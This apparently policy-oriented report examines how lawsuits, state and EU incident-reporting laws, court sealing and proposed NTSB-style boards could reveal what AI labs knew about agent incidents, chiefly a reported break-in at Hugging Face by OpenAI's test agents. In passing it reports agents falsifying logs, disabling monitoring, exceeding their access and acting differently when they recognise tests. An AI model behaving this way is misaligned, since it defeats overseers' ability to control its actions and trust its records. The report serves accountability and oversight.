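California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To prove a practice fraudulent, the state generally has to show only that the public was likely to be deceived. The case therefore involves comparing OpenAI's published promises with its test records, much as the NTSB compared Uber's phone rule with the company's unwatched recordings. The public nuisance claim requires a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights the community shares. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), which concerned lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the companies actually knew of the hazard they created.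 If the court applies that standard to OpenAI, who saw the warnings in May and June, and what they understood, will matter a great deal.

Bonta wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Eighty violations would cost the two defendants $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI, but a court could count violations differently. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties under this law and a related one, which were calculated by counting the company's deceptive communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

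A judge would decide the Unfair Competition claims, because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that there is no right to a jury for such claims. A trial could be unusually informative, because a California judge must explain the factual and legal basis of the decision if either side asks, whereas the jury in the Key Largo case never had to say which criticism of Autopilot it accepted. The state's case could also settle before trial, as Garcia's did. A settlement with the state would normally be public, but the records behind it might not be.

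### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress also write to OpenAI, but a letter from a senator has no legal force. Only a committee can issue a subpoena.

In July 2024, after The Washington Post reported on the rushed testing of GPT-4o, Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues wrote to Altman asking, among other things, whether OpenAI would honour its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied within about ten days that the commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team. But OpenAI had originally promised the computing power for the Superalignment team's work. Under Kwon's broader reading, the company could count almost any safety work towards the total. The senators could not demand the usage logs.

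The letter was still worth sending, because it produced a signed public answer that anyone can compare with later evidence. A company can also decline to answer, as OpenAI did when Representative Pat Ryan and a colleague asked about incidents similar to the one at Hugging Face.

### What the law already requires labs to report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not anyone outside the company can use them. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic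 risk from internal use of their models.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four situations:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
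- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth situation could apply. The agents' falsified logs might qualify, because OpenAI was testing for hacking and not deception. But the company could argue that such small experiments didn't increase any catastrophic risk. A later episode may fit the definition better. Boone reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

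Quite possibly, then, a lab could have dozens of escapes like those in Bonta's count without owing the state a single incident report. If OpenAI did file any, the public wouldn't know, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. The office's first summary, with the companies' names removed, is not due until 2027. The legislature had a defensible reason for secrecy, because attackers can learn from a detailed report which weakness to exploit. That reason applies less to a count of each company's incidents, which would have revealed a gap like the one between 80 and 27 without a lawsuit.

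New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. This deadline is shorter than California's, but it will help only if the incident meets the Act's definition.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, sets out how to comply. It gives signatories five days to make a first report when a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. The code's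 wording fits the Hugging Face incident far better than SB 53's does.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
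| What the public sees | A yearly summary without names | A yearly report from the office | No routine publication of incident reports |
| Models used only internally | Covered | Covered | Disputed |

In the caption of their complaint, Bonta's lawyers cited the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law long predates frontier models, but unlike SB 53 it has no threshold of 50 casualties, and it covers misleading statements of every kind.

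### The European Commission's inquiries

The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The reported plan does not establish that either company did anything wrong, and the Commission has not published its questions or any answers.

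A formal investigation would give the Commission more leverage. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike a senator, it can also fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information.

The Next Web also reported that some lawyers think the Act does not cover this kind of testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on AI models before a company puts them on the market. OpenAI never intended to sell the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so on a plain reading the Act does not apply to its tests.

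There are at least two answers to this. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and if it was already on sale in Europe in July, the exclusion might not cover that part of the test. The Commission also took the view in its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models that a developer's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply throughout a model's life, starting with its training.

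Article 2 also withdraws the exclusion for "testing in real world conditions", but this is of limited help because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents contained. It would be odd if a company that carelessly let its agents reach the internet had fewer obligations to regulators than one that planned a careful real-world trial, but courts may conclude that only the legislature can correct that.

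The lawyers' argument seems strong for a model that a company builds and tests purely for research, and much weaker for one it already sells. Whether the exclusion applies affects access to evidence as well as fines. If it does apply, OpenAI and Anthropic could challenge the Commission's requests for test logs, and European officials might have to rely on what the companies volunteer.

### The suit against five developers

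On 12 November, four days before California sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen and two other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same San Francisco court. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask the court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models.

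The plaintiffs rely heavily on the executives' own warnings. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that things go very badly. These quotations show that the executives took the danger seriously, or at least said they did, but they are poor evidence of how the companies run tests.

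Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic filed a registration statement warning that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to cover. Such documents are stronger evidence than an interview because securities law makes companies liable for misleading investors in them. But risk warnings are usually general, and lawyers write them to protect the company.

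Discovery in this case could produce the same records from five competitors, which no other inquiry has done. The plaintiffs could ask each company for its list of incidents, the number of runs those incidents came from, and its rules for stopping a test. That would be the fairest way to check OpenAI's claim that every major lab has the same problem. California's rules help because they allow discovery on anything relevant to the subject of the case and let plaintiffs demand documents ten days after serving the complaint, without waiting for a judge to set a schedule.

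The companies will probably ask the judge to delay discovery while they try to have the case dismissed, and they have several arguments for dismissal. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it complains about. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert staff time to counter a threat to its mission. The four nonprofits may be able to show that, but they would have to connect the expense to each company's conduct. Besides the Hugging Face incident, their complaint opens with four specific incidents, such as a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The press reports they cite attribute two of the four to OpenAI's agents, two to Anthropic's and none to Google, Meta or SpaceX.

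The requested remedy is a bigger obstacle. California judges can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law where it would make them regulate a complicated industry, a task they prefer to leave to legislators and agencies. An order to halt frontier AI development would be an extreme example of such regulation. A judge who thinks no court could grant it may see little reason to let the plaintiffs read five companies' test records first. A narrower request, such as an order that the companies stop testing hacking agents on systems with a path to the internet, would have a better chance of reaching discovery.

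If the case does get that far, disclosure is more likely because private plaintiffs cannot recover damages under this law. The companies therefore can't end the suit by offering compensation, as Character Technologies and Google could with bereaved families, but they would still seek a protective order.

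## What these sources cannot show

Nearly all the evidence from Uber, Tesla, Cruise and OpenAI was selected after something had gone wrong, which makes it hard to infer how the companies work in an ordinary week. If the suit against five AI developers reaches discovery, outsiders will face the same problem, because the plaintiffs' lawyers may read millions of internal documents and show a judge a few dozen.

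### Which companies and documents come to light

Most of these inquiries followed a death, an injury or a break-in, and *Musk v. Altman* followed a quarrel between founders. Companies that avoided such trouble kept their records private, so there is usually nothing to compare the findings with, though NHTSA did compare Tesla with other carmakers. A company can be careless for a long time before it hurts anyone. An inspector who visited Uber a month before the Tempe crash would probably have found that it was already leaving recordings unwatched.

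Lawyers then choose from whatever the company hands over, which can run to millions of documents. The carmaker GM took 11 years to deal with an ignition switch that could slip and shut off a moving car's engine. The outside inquiry into the delay covered more than 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. Suppose, for illustration, that one document in 100,000 at any company sounds terrible when a lawyer reads it aloud. The GM documents would include about 410 of these, and the 205,000 that Quinn Emanuel reviewed at Cruise would include two, because the GM search was larger, not because GM was less safe.

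A document in a company's files doesn't prove that the right people read it. GM had a 2007 police report suggesting why the airbags in one crash had failed, but the lawyers and engineers it had working on such cases didn't learn of it until 2014, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). This suggests GM was badly organised, which is a different failing from ignoring a known danger.

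Settlements can distort the record in the other direction. A company has the most reason to settle when its documents are most damaging, so those documents may not reach a public trial. Outsiders cannot tell which distortion is larger.

### How much a damaging email proves

Some discoveries should change people's minds much more than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 large companies are careless about safety and 800 are careful. Almost any large company has an alarming email somewhere, so suppose a thorough search would find one at 99 percent of the careless companies and 95 percent of the careful ones. Suppose also that 60 percent of the careless companies have no log of their safety checks, compared with only 5 percent of the careful ones.

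| What investigators find (invented figures) | Careless companies | Careful companies | Chance that the company is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| A damaging email | 198 | 760 | 20.7% |
| No log of safety checks | 120 | 40 | 75% |

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. The odds that a company is careless start at 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Each finding multiplies those odds by the probability of the finding at a careless company divided by its probability at a careful one. For the email, this ratio is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, so the odds barely change. For the missing log, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.05, or 12, which changes the odds from 1 to 4 to 3 to 1.

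Some emails are much stronger evidence than this. For example, we might expect to find a written order from an executive to skip a required test at 30 percent of careless companies and 3 percent of careful ones. Finding one would raise the chance that the company was careless to about 71 percent. An email is strong evidence of carelessness only if careful companies rarely write anything like it, which isn't true of emails that express general worry or contain bad language.

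The missing log is strong evidence of carelessness only if the company never kept one. Tesla told the Key Largo plaintiffs that it had no snapshot of the crash, but it did have one. If careful companies failed to produce their logs 30 percent of the time, because of poor searches or overcautious lawyers, the chance that the company was careless would drop from 75 to 33 percent.

Uber could not document how often managers checked its recordings, and that gap is better evidence of safety practice than most of the angry messages in these cases. The equivalent at a frontier lab would be having no record of who exempted a model from a safety review and why.

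### Why a warning looks clearer afterwards

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 2003 reprint of his 1975 paper, Fischhoff describes giving students in Israel a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34 percent on average. Those whose account also said that the British had won put it at 57 percent. In all 24 such comparisons, covering four events, people who were told an outcome rated it more likely than people who weren't, even when the reported outcome was false.

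Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after serious setbacks. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. An engineer's warning email may similarly seem more important once readers know about the crash.

Later attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success with 890 participants and two failures, although both failures seem to be the same Brazilian study. Experiments that imitate legal decisions are more relevant here and have had more consistent results.

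Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students about a city's new drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ someone to raise the bridge in winter if debris threatened to cause a flood. A flood would cost $1 million, so the precaution was worthwhile only if the annual chance of one exceeded 10 percent. Some students acted as a planning committee before any flood, and the rest acted as jurors after a flood had damaged a bakery. Both groups received nearly the same evidence, including an official memo that warned of flooding and recommended considering a winter operator. Only 24 percent of the planners would have hired one, but 57 percent of the jurors held the city liable for not hiring one.

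Some of the jurors also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine other outcomes, but this made practically no difference. The participants were students who decided alone, and a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame, so real juries could be less affected. But professional training does not remove the bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment with 84 German judges, in which those who knew about the harm judged it more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, by Kneer and Skoczen, reports a similar pattern across ten experiments with 2,043 participants.

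Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear", but that beforehand it is full of conflicting meanings. OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue after the alarm of 27 June. To judge them fairly, we would need to know how many similar alarms they had received that month and how many had proved harmless. OpenAI has not published those numbers. To judge Uber's executives, it would likewise help to know how many other complaints they received in the weeks before Robbie Miller's email.

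Hindsight is less of a problem when the company set the standard itself before the accident. Showing that Uber did not follow its own rule on phones, for example, does not require estimating what it could have foreseen.

### What courts keep sealed

Documents filed in court can be hidden from the public. *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion, Reuters News* (2019), given to a House subcommittee, describes how the agency's journalists used machine learning to search the records of 3.2 million federal suits and found sealed material in at least 65 percent of product liability cases. The journalists then read the dockets of 115 of the largest groups of such cases, which contained nearly 250,000 claims. In about half of the 115, judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety. In 85 percent of those, the judges had given no explanation.

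The journalists could not read the sealed evidence, so they assessed its relevance from unredacted passages and other descriptions. They may have overestimated the importance of some of it. The finding that judges seldom gave reasons for sealing evidence does not depend on those assessments.

*[Sealed Document]* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2026) estimated that federal judges granted at least 90 percent of requests to seal. The researchers read more than 600 of the orders to check whether the rate was high simply because lawyers asked only when they had good grounds. Half of the orders did not cite any legal standard, and most of the others cited the wrong one, usually the weaker test for protective orders. The other side neither openly supported nor opposed about three-quarters of requests, so judges seldom heard an argument against secrecy.

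Sealing is much less common across all civil litigation. About 10 percent of cases that reached summary judgment had at least one sealed document, according to the blog post *Court-Sealed Documents* (2026). Lawsuits over AI products are likely to resemble the big product liability cases more than the average civil suit. However, the academic figures come from cases filed between 2005 and 2011, and judges may now seal documents more or less often.

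Protective orders hide more than sealing does, because most discovery material never reaches the court file. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) found that judges approved 95 to 97 percent of protective orders that both sides had requested. In one case it describes, Brooke Melton died after her Chevrolet stalled on a Georgia highway. Her parents' lawyers discovered that GM had quietly replaced the faulty ignition switch in newer models, but a 2011 protective order barred the family from telling anyone. GM did not recall the cars until 2014, and the eventual death toll was 124. NHTSA's former chief counsel said the agency could have acted sooner with the evidence.

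Companies have several arguments for confidentiality. The lobbyist Al Cortese maintained in Reuters' *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019) that a company's files are private even when they are part of a public case. The law professor Arthur Miller, according to Engstrom and colleagues, argued that without assured secrecy companies would fight every request, discovery would take longer, and judges might refuse access to sensitive material. Engstrom and colleagues doubt the last point, since a document too sensitive to disclose publicly would qualify for a protective order even under stricter rules.

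Protecting users' privacy and avoiding helping attackers are good reasons to redact particular AI companies' documents, but they do not justify sealing safety test results without explanation. A Ford lawyer complained to Congress in 1994 that published allegations mislead the public. Selective quotation can mislead, but sealing the surrounding documents prevents anyone from checking whether a quotation does.

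### How long disclosure takes

The public often learns of an accident within hours but waits much longer for evidence of what the company knew or decided. The table gives the delay for the main cases.

| Event | Evidence about the company's conduct | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot crash near Williston, May 2016 | NTSB report, September 2017 | 16 months |
| Uber crash in Tempe, March 2018 | NTSB report, November 2019 | 20 months |
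| Autopilot crash in Key Largo, April 2019 | Court orders and trial, by August 2025 | Over 6 years |
| GPT-4 test in India, November 2022 | A former employee's account, June 2024; sworn testimony, spring 2026 | 19 months; about 3½ years |
| Altman's alleged statement about legal advice, probably autumn 2023 | Murati's testimony, May 2026 | About 2½ years |
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | Law firm's review, January 2024 | Nearly 4 months |
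| Meta's decisions on AI companions, early 2024 | Court filing, January 2026 | About 2 years |
| Adam Raine's death, April 2025 | OpenAI's internal test records, not public by December 2026 | Over 19 months so far |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | OpenAI's and METR's reports, August 2026 | About 6 weeks |

The two fastest disclosures came from inquiries that the company involved had commissioned or invited, so it had the most control over what they covered. Courts forced Tesla and Meta to release records they would not have volunteered, but this took years.

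Such delays matter more for AI models than for cars, which stay on the road for a decade or more. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo eight months later and GPT-4o six months after that. An investigation of GPT-4 that began at its release and took as long as the NTSB's Tempe investigation would have reported after both successors were out. Technical findings, such as how a particular model got around a filter, may no longer apply by then. Findings about who can waive a safety review stay useful longer, because a company can replace its models without changing how its executives make decisions.

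Long delays also weaken a lawsuit's effect on the people responsible. By the time a jury hears about a decision, the executives who made it may have left, and the company can say it has since changed its procedures.

### Whether discovery makes companies safer

Some scholars value discovery more for its effect on how companies behave than for the facts it uncovers. In *Discovery as Regulation*, Zambrano (2020) compares it to a federal agency's subpoena power and argues that the prospect of disclosure deters harm and shapes whole industries' practices. In *When All Else Fails*, Wagner (2006) argues that lawsuits are sometimes the only way to make products safer, when manufacturers conceal the information that regulators would need.

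Tobacco is the classic example. In the early suits, protective orders stopped plaintiffs' lawyers from sharing what they found, so each had to start from scratch against companies with far more money. That changed in the 1990s, when states sued. A 1998 settlement with Minnesota opened millions of pages of the companies' files to the public, and in 2006 a federal judge relied heavily on internal documents when she found that the companies had deceived the public for decades about smoking.

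Car roofs are a less clear-cut example. GM's records showed that stronger roofs would save lives in rollover crashes, according to Levine and Girion, but judges kept the records secret for a decade. A Los Angeles judge released them in 2004 to plaintiffs who wanted to show them to regulators, and NHTSA strengthened its roof standard in 2009. Reuters' *How Plaintiff Lawyers Help Corporate America Keep Its Secrets* (2019) credits the change to a years-long campaign to expose the evidence. The documents probably helped, but Congress had also ordered NHTSA in 2005 to write a tougher rule.

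People tell these stories because discovery worked in them, so the stories cannot show how often discovery works. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* reviewed the wider evidence and called the record of product liability "mixed". It concluded that liability sometimes encourages new safety measures, but that unpredictable awards are especially damaging to new products with uncertain risks. The institute generally favours less regulation and litigation, but the experiments on hindsight give some support to its complaint about how courts handle uncertainty.

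Companies may instead respond to legal discovery by writing less down. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with computer break-ins. They found that lawyers often direct the response to a break-in so that legal privilege will cover it, which may leave clients less secure in the long run. According to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, some lawyers said they tried to prevent risk assessments that used red labels or otherwise showed glaring weaknesses.

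GM's engineers worked under similar pressure. A 2008 training presentation, which NHTSA made public in 2014, advised staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "deathtrap" in reports. Some employees told GM's outside investigators that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want them to. Asking engineers to write factually is reasonable, but they will find it harder to warn colleagues about a defect if they may not use the word.

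The tobacco litigation shows both that lawsuits can reveal a company's conduct and that legal privilege can help hide it. The companies had used lawyers to steer research and keep unwelcome results privileged. Discovery eventually produced documents showing this, but only after a Minnesota court had rejected the companies' privilege claims over tens of thousands of documents.

The evidence that lawyers discourage written records is fairly direct, because it comes from interviews with people who do the work. But interviews cannot measure how much this harms security. The study is especially relevant to frontier labs because outside lawyers were also closely involved in OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in.

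AI developers need logs to train and debug their models, so an agent's transcript usually exists even when keeping it creates legal risk. Two managers arguing about whether to stop a test can much more easily avoid leaving a record by talking on the phone. If fear of lawsuits changes what labs record, future investigators may find very little evidence of why people allowed an AI system to act as it did, even when they have excellent evidence of its actions.

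### Risks that leave no plaintiff and no wreckage

A lawsuit needs an injured person who can identify who caused the harm, and a crash investigation needs a crash. Neither would follow if an AI agent disabled its monitoring during a test and then did nothing harmful. The theft of a model's weights would not lead to either, because the developer may not notice it and the harm may come years later, from someone else's computer. A model may also behave well in safety tests because it recognises them as tests, as newer Claude models may have done at AISI, and no accident would prompt outsiders to investigate.

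Other risks injure people, but the harm is too spread out for a lawsuit. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* gives the example of many smokestacks that together make people ill, where trying to match each patient to one smokestack is pointless. If several companies' chatbots each gave slightly bad medical advice to millions of people, more people might die, but few families could prove that a chatbot was the cause. The Raines could sue because they had months of their son's conversations with one product.

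According to the same source, lawsuits work badly when a company is too poor to pay for the harm it causes, because the threat of damages can't deter it from risking more than it owns. This applies even to a very rich company if the harm is large enough.

*Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* suggests that lawsuits can be a cheaper way than regulation to control very unlikely accidents, because the government doesn't have to write and enforce rules for events that seldom happen. This works for a rare fault in a kettle, where the maker can compensate the first few victims and correct the design, but not when the first accident has to be prevented.

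## Whether AI needs its own accident investigation board

The NTSB's *Who We Are and What We Do* explains that Congress charged the agency with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States. It must do so whether or not the airline agrees. No federal agency has the same duty when an AI agent breaks out of a test. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports on a September article by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who wrote that, as far as they knew, outsiders had examined the Hugging Face incident only "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want Congress to create a federal body modelled on the NTSB.

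### How the NTSB's powers compare with METR's access

| | NTSB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to investigate | Congress for aviation accidents, the NTSB for most highway crashes | OpenAI |
| Who sets the scope | The NTSB, which can widen it at any time | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on seven questions |
| Records | The NTSB can copy them or issue a subpoena | OpenAI supplied them on request |
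| Staff | Anyone with relevant knowledge | Nine researchers who agreed to talk |
| Publication | The Board decides | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Funding | Congress | METR's donors, plus free credits from OpenAI |
| Follow-up | The NTSB tracks and publishes the response to each recommendation | None |

An investigator's freedom to widen the scope of an inquiry probably matters most. The NTSB went to Tempe because a car had hit a pedestrian, and it ended up examining Uber's disciplinary files. METR could not widen its inquiry in this way at OpenAI, and no outsider has yet published an account of why staff let the hacking test continue after the alarm of 27 June.

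Funding may matter least. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, about half of what the NTSB spends in a year. But donors can lose interest, and funding does not give METR the right to see documents.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, sensibly proposed a law requiring companies to submit to an investigation once an incident reaches a set severity. The commenter argued that METR's investigation was not independent in any sense, because OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite anyone next time. That goes too far, since METR contradicted OpenAI's explanation of the attack.

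An AI accident investigation board would need technical expertise as well as legal power. After the Williston crash, the NTSB could demand the car's log but needed Tesla to decode it. METR's researchers understood the technology but had no power to demand evidence. Arnold and Llerena propose a federal body that can compel evidence and bring in groups like METR to help interpret it.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

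The US government has already tried a board of this kind for computer break-ins. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, after Russian spies used software from SolarWinds to get into federal agencies. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, the committee's chairman compared the board's role to the NTSB's.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was much weaker than the NTSB. It had no subpoena power, and its members had other jobs, some at security companies and others at agencies such as the Defense and Justice Departments. Herr (2024), who studies cybersecurity policy at the Atlantic Council, told senators that the board needed to be free of conflicts of interest in both industry and government. Members from both had such conflicts, because a break-in can expose an agency's mistakes as well as a company's. The board never published a review of the SolarWinds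 attack, which had led to its creation.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's third review, published in April 2024, nevertheless showed what such a board could do. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen signing key, which let them forge logins, to break into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board found that the intrusion was preventable and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", the same word the NTSB had used about Uber.

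The board also got Microsoft to correct a September 2023 post explaining how the hackers had probably obtained the key. That November, the company told the board that the explanation was inaccurate, but it did not update the post until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Without investigators from outside the company, the public might still believe the original explanation.

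In January 2025, on the first day of the second Trump administration, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including the board's members. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telephone companies, and never published its findings. Four Democratic senators told the department's new head, Kristi Noem, that the board was vital to national security, ExecutiveGov reported.

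The board was easy to shut down because it rested only on an executive order. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) had warned a year earlier that such a body needed protection from "both market tumult and government turnover". DHS (2023) had drafted a law that would have made the board permanent and let two-thirds of its members open a review without the government's approval, but Congress did not pass it.

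A law would help protect the board's independence but cannot guarantee it. Under the NTSB's statute, the president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, yet President Trump dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

### The bills before Congress

Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The president would appoint five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts. It would work separately from regulators and would not assign legal fault.

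The proposal would fix the Cyber Safety Review Board's main weaknesses, but its criteria for starting a review look too narrow. According to Johnson, the board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, along with near misses. Whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified would depend on whether a company that hosts AI models counts as critical infrastructure. An agent that disabled its monitoring without hacking anyone might not qualify, and a chatbot's conversations with a suicidal teenager would not.

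A bipartisan bill followed in November that would create a review board for both cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). DiMolfetta linked the bill to a series of technology outages. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use. A board that examines outages as well as hacks would have more to do between AI incidents, and bipartisan support gives it a better chance of surviving a change of government.

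Neither bill appears to have passed by December 2026. Bills lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

Senator Mark Warner has focused on collecting incident reports. In 2024 he and Senator Thom Tillis proposed a voluntary database of AI security incidents, including near misses, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Sens. Warner, Tillis offer bill to bolster tracking of AI-powered cybersecurity incidents* (2024). Warner introduced a new bill on tracking AI incidents on 21 July 2026, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in the same day. A database can show that a type of failure keeps recurring, but someone still has to investigate the cause.

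States could also act first. Fox-Sowell's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework from the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation, that sets out procedures for states.

### What researchers have proposed

Arnold and Llerena's September 2026 proposal includes limits and protections meant to reassure AI companies. Investigations would open only on clear triggers and cover only the incident itself, a single agency would have priority, and the law would protect some confidential information. Restricting investigations to a single incident could be a mistake if Congress took it literally. In its Uber investigation, the NTSB asked for records of earlier crashes and incidents. METR's terms at OpenAI ruled out that kind of search.

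In aviation, airlines operate aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates them, and the NTSB investigates accidents. *Beyond Training* (September 2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them. It cites Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the EU to separate incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigators. A regulator that investigates an accident may have to examine its own mistakes, as the NTSB's criticism of Arizona's transportation department shows.

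METR published its own proposal on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. METR asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The group had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

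METR wants investigators to find out what in a model's training produced its behaviour. To do this, they would need to run the model in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR interviewed staff at OpenAI but could not run the main model or study its training.

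The case for this deeper work is that investigators cannot tell from a harmful action alone what caused it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that researchers who looked more closely at alarming behaviour by AI models have mostly found benign explanations. An agent that deletes a log may be hiding something or clearing disk space. These causes need different remedies, and investigators who read only the transcript could easily choose the wrong one.

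METR's proposal and Arnold and Llerena's complement each other fairly well. METR's gives more detail than the others on what to investigate, but it depends on companies agreeing. Arnold and Llerena's would not need companies to agree, though their article covers how to establish a cause in less detail.

The idea predates all of these incidents. OODA Loop's *Is It Time for an AI NTSB?* (2023) pointed to earlier work on AI accidents by Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member. Methods have developed slowly since then, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still calls incident analysis "nascent" in AI safety.

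### A flight recorder for AI agents

Airliners carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit voices and sounds. Similarly, investigators of AI incidents need records of what the agents did and of what people knew and decided.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. The Hugging Face incident shows why it matters how these records are kept. Most of the transcripts METR received lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' software containers had restarted. The transcripts also did not give the time of each action. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but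 could not rule it out.

A useful recorder would timestamp every action and store the record where the agent cannot reach it. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat such tools as security-critical because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The same month, METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

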